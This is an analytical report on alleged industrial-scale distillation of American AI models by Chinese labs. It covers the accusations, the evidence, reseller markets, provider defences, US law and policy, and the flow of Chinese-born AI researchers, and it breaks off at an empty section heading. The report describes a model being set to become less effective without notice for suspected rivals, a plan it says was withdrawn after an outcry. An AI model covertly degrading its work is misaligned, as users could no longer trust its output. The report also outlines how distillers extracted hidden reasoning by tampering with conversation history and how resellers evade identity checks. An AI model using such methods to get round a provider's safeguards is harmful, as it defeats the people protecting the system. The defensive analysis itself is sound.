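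In a memo to the House select committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees getting around its access restrictions, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI as saying that Chinese developers have moved beyond copying reasoning traces to longer processes that generate, clean and rank training data. Google reported the same day that one campaign had sent its Gemini models more than 100,000 prompts to reproduce their reasoning in languages other than English. Computer Weekly does not name any company behind that campaign.

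Anthropic published the first large figures on 23 February, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for just over 150,000. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

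In April, after the White House memo on industrial-scale distillation, the State Department sent its posts a cable naming the same three companies, TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'* reported. In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba, in a letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had carried out the largest known distillation attack on the company, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

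Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the leading American models, on 16 July. Six days later Michael Kratsios of the White House said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model, to develop it. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, he described an internal platform that let Moonshot switch quickly between ways of reaching American models. He also said that Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia chips covered by US export controls and had used such chips in Thailand, probably for training.

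The fullest government accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory (AA26-251A) that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September. The agencies wrote that six companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They listed the models each company targeted and the skills it wanted. For example, Zhipu had used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop step-by-step reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

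Also in September, Anthropic reported campaigns by seven labs since February. It wrote that Alibaba's traffic had peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day and that Alibaba had used Claude's answers to develop Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. For the first time, it also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own and kept exchanges to train on. It said Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, and that SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

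*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot too, on 30 September. OpenAI had found a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which began on 1 July and which it shut down by 28 July. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that on 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw up to 16,000 requests using one prompting technique, from more than 4,000 users, and later found over 15,000 users sending similar prompts. Nobody had hacked OpenAI's systems or accessed stored conversations.

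The latest accusation came from The Information, which reported in late October, citing people with direct knowledge, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*.

### Logs that only the accuser can read

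Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using network addresses, the technical data attached to requests, and the infrastructure behind them. In February it gave a few details. The data on some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might also switch quickly, so this would prove little alone, but it adds to the other evidence.

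Nobody outside Anthropic can check its distillation claims. In Linwei Ding's criminal case, prosecutors had to show his lawyers the upload records and let them question Google's witnesses. The distillation accusations appeared in blog posts, letters and an advisory, and the accused companies have had no such chance to test the evidence.

Resellers make attribution harder. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic had to work out which company was behind which requests. A mistake would be more likely to make a company's total too high or too low than to implicate a company that had collected nothing.

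The totals also count exchanges that never became training examples. Of the more than 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Zhipu over ten days in June, most were used to clean up answers that Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure. The agencies write that MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool for everyday software work. Moonshot's customers sent some of the requests in its total, and Anthropic claims only that Moonshot saved at least a portion of those. But Anthropic can't tell from its logs how many transcripts a lab bought from someone else, so a company's total could understate the data it had for training.

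### Other witnesses

OpenAI and Anthropic have separate logs, and both report that people connected with Moonshot used the same kind of trick in the summer of 2026 to recover hidden reasoning. This is the best corroboration between companies so far. It would be stronger if the two did not exchange information on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, since one may have told the other whom to suspect.

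OpenAI also claimed less than some headlines suggested. It attributed only a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot and could not tell whether all the operators belonged together, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*. That attribution leaves open whether these people were acting on Moonshot's orders.

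The three agencies evidently had information beyond Anthropic's data, because they list Gemini and Grok models and name StepFun, which Anthropic does not. That information could have come from Google, xAI or the agencies' own intelligence. The agencies assert what DeepSeek and Moonshot each took but don't explain how they know.

Some entries in the advisory are also wrong or careless. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. The original V3 and R1 came out in December 2024 and January 2025, before most of the listed models. DeepSeek updated both during 2025, so the agencies may mean later versions. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight model that anyone can download,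 and counts Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image twice, once under its nickname, Nano Banana. These problems don't refute the main charge, but they are a reason not to rely on any single entry.

The agencies state that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". In US intelligence reports, "likely" conventionally means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the government could be aware of the activity without directing it. Awareness is also a modest claim, since OpenAI had publicly accused DeepSeek in January 2025 and anyone in Beijing who followed the news knew about it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* summarises the advisory as saying that China's leaders tacitly encourage the practice, which is a stronger claim than the agencies' own wording.

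Chinese documents give some support to a version of that stronger claim. In November Reuters published a review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. According to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carried the report, Chinese authorities encourage distillation in general in the government documents, to make AI cheaper for industry, but do not tell companies to distil American models. Eight agencies published such guidance in January 2026, as part of a plan for AI in manufacturing.

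The Reuters review matters because its evidence comes from Chinese sources that others can read. Besides the Shanghai Jiao Tong University work with OpenAI's o1, it includes an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then scored it and trained smaller Qwen models on it. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for groups of AI agents and trained a small model on them. Reuters also found companies developing software to automate the process and specialists preparing the data.

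An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Together the reviews show that Chinese institutions, including one of the accused companies, have trained models on American outputs. But the published projects are mostly small, and they used older models. They do not confirm the vast covert campaigns that Anthropic describes.

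### From collected answers to a better model

Anthropic has direct evidence of training in at least one case. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, so Claude's logs would have recorded this. Anthropic states just as firmly that Alibaba trained Qwen models on Claude's answers, but does not explain how it knows. Anthropic may have seen what the answers were for because Alibaba used Claude to build training infrastructure.

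Outsiders have examined Kimi K3 more closely than any other accused model. Soon after its release, users posted screenshots in which K3 called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. Colville's *Moonshot, Revisited* reports that Greenblatt concluded Moonshot had trained K3 on data from an older Claude model but not from Fable 5.

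A model that identifies itself as Claude has probably learned from Claude's answers, wherever its developer found them. But The Insider reported Greenblatt's analysis before Moonshot published K3's weights, so he was presumably questioning K3 through Moonshot's service. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot was forwarding some requests to Claude that summer, an answer of "I am Claude" may have come from Claude itself. Anyone can now rule out forwarding by running the published weights themselves.

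Researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk compared the reasoning of open-weight models with the hidden reasoning of American ones. The Indian Express's *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reports that K3's reasoning on some questions was strikingly similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, did not resemble Claude Opus in this way. This makes it less likely that all good reasoning models sound alike. But the researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation".

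The public evidence fits training on Claude Opus better than the White House's claim about Fable 5. Greenblatt found no sign of Fable 5 in K3, and Opus is the only model Anthropic names in its account of Moonshot. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card on 9 June, about five weeks before Moonshot released K3. That may have been long enough to add some fine-tuning data. The agencies, which repeat the claim, may have unpublished evidence. Moonshot could also have obtained Fable 5 outputs without any campaign of its own. Colville notes that people openly offer datasets on Hugging Face, described as Fable 5's outputs, for distillation.

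OpenAI's evidence about Moonshot has a similar timing problem. The campaign OpenAI disrupted ran at low volume until late July and peaked eight days after K3's release, so most of what Moonshot collected could only have contributed to a later model.

None of these findings measures how much distillation improved the companies' models. That would require training the same model with and without the American answers, and only the accused companies could run that comparison on their own models. The agencies nonetheless call distillation the core of the six companies' development, inferring this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale doesn't show this, because the fine-tuning experiments showed that the effect of a set of answers depends heavily on its content and on the model trained on it.

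A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the three gave figures to support their view.

In the advisory, the agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek had already explained in its V3 technical report that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Buying the data would have added little to it. At the end of 2024, OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of GPT-4o's output, so a billion tokens would have cost about $10,000, and a few times more from a reasoning model.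 If DeepSeek saved a large sum, it did so by avoiding the research needed to produce such answers itself. The agencies don't estimate that saving.

### Beijing's answer and the companies' silence

Chinese officials have denied the accusations. After the White House memo in April, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called them groundless and a deliberate attack on the development of China's AI industry. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, said much the same about the September advisory. Neither addressed specific accounts or models.

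US Commerce Department officials privately raised the collection of American outputs with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July and warned that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against such theft, but made no concrete commitment, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. Chinese developers have meanwhile asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, which suggests that some of them come close to that boundary.

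The accused companies have mostly said nothing. None of the six that the agencies named responded to requests for comment, The Next Web reported, and as of July, Moonshot had not answered the accusations against it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI president says Kimi K3 ‘pretty good’*. Silence is weak evidence of guilt, since a lawyer might advise an innocent company to stay silent too. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, met three of Moonshot's researchers in April and came away thinking that people who call the lab incapable of innovation are wrong. He warned that the lab was on a charm offensive and that the meeting could not settle whether the alleged extraction happened.

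Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, told the Global Times in June that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms. In September Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying harvested transcripts.

The regulators in Chengdu were right that distillation is a standard technique, and it is not illegal in itself. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta publishes open-weight models, defended it as "an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works". The accusers don't dispute this. Anthropic objects to covert collection on an industrial scale, usually through fraud, and alleges that the resellers used stolen credit cards and customers' stolen credentials. Using those would be a crime whatever the buyer did with the answers. The legal position would be much less clear for a lab that bought transcripts from a vendor or used its own paid account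 against the terms of service.

### Whose data trained the American models?

The most common reply to the accusers is that they built their own models on other people's work without permission. On the day of Anthropic's February post, Elon Musk, whose company xAI is a competitor, wrote that Anthropic was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over more than seven million pirated books. Music publishers are suing it for $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs, and OpenAI faces a dozen consolidated copyright cases in New York, Computer Weekly reports. Anthropic argued in a case brought by music publishers that nobody could license enough text to train a model like Claude "at any price".

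The comparison is fairly close. In the case over the books, a judge ruled in June 2025 that training on them was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to keep a library of pirated copies. Similarly, training on a model's answers may be lawful even if the way of getting them was not. Authors and AI providers also both complain that a competitor used their work to make a substitute for it. The providers can argue that their case differs because their terms forbid customers to use outputs for competing models, and the accused labs allegedly lied about who they were to become customers. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their own use of other people's material differed from the Chinese companies' conduct, but none had replied when it published.

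American companies also train on the outputs of Chinese models, as CTGT did with its financial questions. They usually don't need false accounts to do this, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models.

The double standard weakens the accusers' moral case and may weaken their legal one, but it is irrelevant to whether Alibaba or Moonshot did what Anthropic alleges.

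### What the accusers stand to gain

OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public while Chinese labs offer similar models at a fraction of the price. K3's release unsettled markets and raised doubts about both companies' business models. Investors who believe that K3 owes its quality to Claude will worry less that Moonshot could have built it alone. Anthropic also campaigns for chip controls, and its account of distillation helps it defend them.

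The accusation was also useful to the US government. Axios noted that the White House memo came a month before President Trump's trip to Beijing, where he was expected to seek economic concessions. By November, distillation was one of the disputes between the two governments ahead of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

The accusing companies also have reasons not to exaggerate. A company that reports 24,000 fraudulent accounts is admitting that its checks failed to stop them, and customers may ask what else the checks missed. OpenAI also held back when it could easily have made an accusation. On 21 July its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled its models, although the campaign that OpenAI later described was already under way. The companies have reason to report the number of exchanges carefully, because a lawsuit could force them to produce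 the records. Exaggerating how much the answers improved Chinese models is less risky, because only the accused labs could disprove such claims, but the case for tighter controls depends most on them.

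## Can unauthorised distillation be stopped?

Unauthorised distillation probably can't be stopped completely. American providers can make it slower and less productive, and Anthropic reports that it has greatly reduced the leakage of Claude's hidden reasoning since the end of August 2026. But the resellers who supply Chinese labs also earn money from many ordinary customers, and US law is poorly suited to dealing with the practice. By mid-November the US government had not sanctioned or blacklisted any company for it.

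### Identity checks and the reseller market

American providers enforce their regional blocks by checking where a request comes from, asking for a phone number and a payment card, and sometimes running a live biometric check. Honest customers lose a little time and privacy, and those without a card or document the provider accepts lose access altogether. Blocking China also shuts out students, professors and programmers with no connection to an AI lab.

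Many of them buy access anyway. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes the market that serves them, drawing on research by Zilan Qian for ChinaTalk. Some businesses open or buy accounts in bulk, and others supply foreign phone numbers, take payment in local currency or forge identity documents. If forged documents aren't enough, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to pass the identity check. Companies known as transfer stations then relay the customers' requests and hide where they came from.

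Access through a transfer station can cost 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. The operators use up the free credits that providers give to new accounts, split one subscription among several customers, and sometimes charge for the best model while sending requests to a cheaper one. They also sell Chinese model developers transcripts of their customers' requests and the answers. A lab that buys these transcripts never contacts the American provider, so the provider cannot identify it by checking customers or traffic. The transcripts are probably worse training material than a lab would get from its own distillation campaign, because the customers did not write their requests to train a model and some of the answers may come from the wrong model.

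Resellers also make a lab's own distillation campaign hard to detect. In its June letter to lawmakers, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days to more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts linked to Alibaba. That averages at most 26 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer could easily exceed in an afternoon. Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts. In February Anthropic gave the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which seems harmless on its own but suspicious when thousands of near-copies arrive. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, the company also compares payment methods and the timing of requests, and has banned some accounts less than two hours after a campaign began.

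### Protecting the hidden reasoning

Hiding or summarising reasoning traces makes it harder for honest users to check how a model reached its answer. The model still needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so Claude returns the trace to the customer's software in encrypted blocks, which the software sends back with the next request. Distillers found that they could get Claude to reveal what was in the blocks by tampering with the earlier conversation.

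Anthropic's countermeasure, described on its help page *Preserved thinking*, checks that the conversation before a block is unchanged. If it has changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the block dropped instead. The check applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2 through the programming interface. On four slightly older models, it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse among new accounts. A reseller with older accounts could presumably still use the trick on those four models.

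Some honest developers also edit earlier turns, for instance to shorten a long conversation or change the available tools mid-task. They must now either rewrite that part of their software or drop the blocks, and dropping them can greatly increase the number of tokens the model has to generate. Anthropic offers replacements for the most common edits.

On several models, only the account that created a reasoning block, or a linked account, can now use it. This stops distillers from moving their transcripts to new accounts after a ban. It should also make second-hand transcripts less valuable, because buyers get the answers without usable reasoning.

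Anthropic has added a two-stage filter for requests meant to extract its models' reasoning. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company says the filter has a false positive rate below 0.1 percent and is about as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to build biological weapons.

Even at that rate, many of the requests the filter blocks could be honest. If distillers sent 1 percent of a million requests, a filter that caught 95 percent of theirs and wrongly blocked 0.1 percent of the rest would block 9,500 of their requests and 990 honest ones, so roughly one blocked request in ten would be a mistake. If distillers sent only 0.1 percent of the requests, about half would be mistakes. The better the other defences work, then, the larger the share of honest requests among those the filter blocks. Some honest users also pay for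 blocked requests. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for certain blocked requests even when Claude returned nothing. The charge is meant to make repeated attempts expensive.

### Ninety to 99 percent less

On 12 October Anthropic published its first estimate of the new methods' combined effect in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). Early evidence suggested that they had cut the data that distillers harvest by "around 90 to 99%". The figure refers to reasoning tokens extracted from Anthropic's own platform. It rests on internal measurements that no outsider has audited, and Anthropic admits it doesn't know how long the defences will remain effective.

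The remaining traffic could still be useful to distillers. If the traffic that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 151 million exchanges in three months to between 1.5 million and 15 million. Lambert puts a normal fine-tuning set at about a million prompts. Distillers can also keep collecting visible answers, which gave OpenAI's test models much of the benefit once they had enough reinforcement learning.

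Distillers can also switch providers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has asked other American model providers and cloud platforms to adopt similar defences, arguing that distillers would otherwise move to the least protected service. The Information reported in October that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which would fit such a move, though they may simply have wanted the strongest teacher model. Competitors also have a financial reason not to adopt these defences. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic, as The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports, and a provider with weaker checks would pick up some of that revenue.

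### Quietly spoiling the answers

Blocked distillers know that the provider has noticed them, so they can change the prompt or the account and try again. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommended in their September advisory that providers quietly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A lab that didn't notice the changes would train on worse data, and a lab that suspected them would have to check everything it had collected.

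Nobody has published a test of how well this works against a large campaign, but Anthropic has seen how honest users react to a similar measure. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, requests from suspected distillers went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user, according to the post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. For people who seemed to be developing their own advanced language models, Fable would instead become less effective without notice. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to model documentation quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI.

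Willison reported that the outcry led Anthropic to apologise within days and agree to make the changes visible. The objection seems to have been more about trust than the number of people affected, since no customer could rule out being one of them. A researcher who got a bad result from Fable couldn't tell whether the model was weak or the company had weakened it. Any provider that followed the advisory would create the same doubt, and its customers could not appeal a mistake they did not know about.

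### The trouble with the law

American law has four obvious tools against distillation, and none is fully effective. Contract law is the simplest, but the party that accepted the provider's terms of service is often a reseller using a false name. Even if the provider could trace the account to a lab, it would struggle to collect damages from a company with no assets outside China.

Answers that a company sells to the public are unlikely to qualify as trade secrets. A model's hidden reasoning is more likely to qualify, because the provider encrypts it and spends money to prevent its extraction.

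Copyright offers even less protection. US law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in 2025 in a case about a computer-generated picture, so Anthropic probably has no copyright in Claude's answers. Even if it did, a lab could claim that training on them was fair use, as Anthropic successfully argued about the books it trained on.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021, ruling that a police officer who was entitled to search a database did not violate the Act by doing so for a forbidden purpose. By the same logic, a paying customer who only misuses Claude's answers probably does not violate it either. Someone who uses fake credentials to get past a ban has a much weaker defence. But that person may be a reseller, and a lab that only bought the transcripts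 did not access Claude itself.

### Washington's response

The main White House document on distillation is NSTM-4, a memo that Michael Kratsios sent to federal agencies on 23 April 2026. It committed the administration to share information about campaigns with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices for stopping distillation, and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, called these steps reasonable but much like the ineffective measures taken against Chinese intellectual property theft over the past 20 years. Only the "range of measures" would penalise distillers, and the memo promised only to explore them. Uren also regretted that the memo left out chip controls, which he considers the government's most effective tool.

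The State Department told American diplomats in a cable to raise the matter with their host governments, and it sent a formal protest to Beijing.

The administration has been more hesitant about penalties. Reuters reported in June that it had planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that requires American exporters to get a licence before supplying a listed company, but had held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when distillation amounted to theft, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Talks in Chengdu that month produced no concrete Chinese commitment. In mid-October, Zhou found that Washington had still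 not listed anyone over distillation, and a month later Hansen (2026) was still urging it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

In October, by contrast, the State Department sanctioned Linwei Ding's start-up and its backers under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. According to Just Security, the legal basis for using the Act against distillers would be less settled. A jury found that Ding's documents were trade secrets, and his defunct company was a far less sensitive target than Alibaba.

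President Trump met Xi Jinping on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen and said afterwards that they had talked about AI. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report, lists few concrete gains for Trump and no commitment on distillation. The Commerce Department's new restrictions on access to advanced chips took effect the same day. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. The administration therefore has a reason to avoid new penalties before then.

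Congress has several proposals before it. Zhou describes some of them, and Kasanmascheff describes others in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Deter foreign companies from copying American models | Not passed by mid-November |
| Bill by Senators Hagerty and Kim | Impose sanctions over distillation | Planned |
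| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Bar federal agencies from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on them | Introduced in the House on 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Bar the Defense Department from using models linked to DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese developers, or models derived from them | Proposed; not law |
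| Chip amendment to the Senate's defence bill | Ban exports of some of the most powerful chips to China | Proposed; the House bill has no equivalent |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences | Passed a House committee 42–2 in January |

Only the first two target distillation itself. The procurement bans would deprive Chinese developers of some American customers, but they would not stop anyone from collecting answers. Section 1651 also covers models that a developer has distilled from a restricted one, so it could apply to American models trained on the outputs of Chinese ones, such as CTGT's. Lawmakers hope to pass the defence bill by the end of the year. Any separate bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

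### Does it matter if the market survives?

Uren thinks the United States cannot defeat the resellers. Their trade is profitable, professors and programmers finance it along with the labs, and he expects it to adjust to any restriction short of an outright ban. He is probably right about the market as a whole, but the defenders only need to make distillation a worse choice for a lab than doing its own research.

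Higher prices alone are unlikely to stop unauthorised distillation. At GPT-4o's 2024 price, the 300 billion tokens estimated for the largest reported campaign would cost $3 million, or between $300,000 and $900,000 at a reseller's discount. Even if the provider managed to eliminate the discount and charged five times as much, the bill would be $15 million, a small sum for a company spending hundreds of millions on a leading system. Technical defences can do more by reducing how much of the model's reasoning a lab can collect and by delaying that collection until the model is out of date.

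Just Security argues that companies can't change the incentives by themselves, because a lab that they catch loses some accounts and nothing else. Its article proposes that the government raise the penalty in three stages and say at each one what a lab must do to have it lifted:

1. The Commerce Department adds DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. For this it needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that they threaten US interests, a much lower standard than a criminal court's.
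2. The president creates a sanctions programme for the theft of AI capabilities. It bars American cloud companies from renting the listed labs computing power for training, and it targets the individuals and resellers behind the campaigns.
3. If the labs continue, the government blocks their property and dealings with Americans. Foreign cloud companies that serve them risk the same treatment.

The first stage looks weak. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025 for its contribution to Chinese military modernisation, and Anthropic accuses it of distilling Claude a year and a half later. Companies have also set up new subsidiaries within weeks of being added to the list. The later stages would do more damage, but also to companies outside China, and Beijing could respond by restricting exports of rare earths, which American industry cannot easily replace. Uren, though pessimistic,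 agrees that penalties on named companies look more promising than a campaign against the resellers, but he doubts that Trump would risk the wider relationship with China to impose them. Alibaba is the most exposed to such penalties because its shares are listed in New York and it does business in the United States.

David Sacks has suggested that good technical defences could make government action less urgent. His argument would be stronger if Anthropic's figures hold up and other providers match them. So far, one company has reported a large effect on its own platform over a few weeks.

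### Withholding the strongest models

A company could also stop selling its best model, which would keep distillers from using it and protect any lead the company has inside the lab. The United States tried a version of this in June 2026, when export controls covered Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Uren thinks the controls probably would have prevented Chinese distillation of both models, but only because they kept nearly everybody from using them. The government had lifted the controls by 30 June.

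If a developer withheld its model from sale, it would give up the revenue that pays for the next one, and honest customers would lose the best tool on the market. Releasing the model only to vetted customers would reduce both losses and leave fewer accounts to watch, but it depends on none of those customers passing on the model's answers. It also works only if the other leading companies do the same. If one of them sells a model nearly as good, distillers will use that one.

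## Do Chinese-born researchers carry US capabilities to China, or sustain the US lead?

Chinese-born researchers have so far done much more to sustain the US lead than to carry US capabilities to China. Most of those who come to the US for a doctorate stay, and people with an undergraduate degree from China make up about a third of the leading AI researchers working in the United States. A few go back each year, some to run Chinese labs, and they can legally use much of what they learned. A growing number never come to the US, so its hiring rules don't affect them.

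Counts of Chinese researchers are usually based on where people earned their first degree, because birthplaces are rarely public. This method misses someone born in Shanghai who went to college in Boston, and it doesn't establish citizenship.

### Where the leading researchers work

The best-known studies count researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions. MacroPolo (2020), the research arm of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, made the first count from 175 randomly chosen papers at the 2019 conference, which had 675 authors between them. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) covered the 2022 conference. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, Carnegie Endowment, September 2026) covered the 2025 conference.

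The 2019 figures below are from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). The later figures are Ma and Yang's, as reported in the Korean newspaper 세계일보 (*최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상*).

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| First degree from the US | 20% | 20% | 13% |
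| Working in the US | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| China-educated authors who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |
| China-educated authors who work in the US | 56% | 32% | 21% |

The columns are not strictly comparable. The 2019 sample is small, and MacroPolo assigned researchers to the country where their employer is headquartered, so a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing lab counted as working in the United States. MacroPolo's figures for 2022 were 42 percent in the United States and 28 percent in China. But the direction is the same in every count. The Economist analysed more than 4,000 authors from 2025 and found that 51 percent had started out in China, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*.

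China's share of the workforce rose by about 14 points between 2022 and 2025. Roughly half of that rise came from the larger number of Chinese graduates in the sample. If these graduates had stayed in China at the 2022 rate, China's share would have reached about 33 percent. The rest came from a higher proportion of them working in China. Ma attributes this to a "push and pull" between harder entry to the United States and a strong domestic industry whose pay now comes fairly close to Silicon Valley's, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026).

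Ma and Yang could trace the education of 40 percent of the 2025 authors, or 10,280 people, and the other 60 percent may differ. The sample also includes only people who publish. OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of their valuable work out of conferences, so the sample probably omits many of the researchers who could leak the most. Between 2022 and 2025, Google fell from first to seventh among the institutions in the sample, while Peking University rose to first. Some of Google's fall may reflect greater secrecy rather than a loss of staff.

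In the 2025 sample, 3,514 authors worked in the United States, and about 1,250 of them (36 percent) had a first degree from China, up from about 32 percent in 2022. American employers came to depend more on China-educated researchers even though they attracted a smaller share of each Chinese cohort, because their other sources of talent shrank faster.

Information on the teams inside the labs is patchier. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post article by Ma, mentions a leaked list showing that half of the first members of Meta's Superintelligence Labs came from China. It also cites an analysis by The Economist, which found that 15 percent of the people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one Chinese degree. That figure excludes people born in China who earned all their degrees elsewhere.

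### Who goes back

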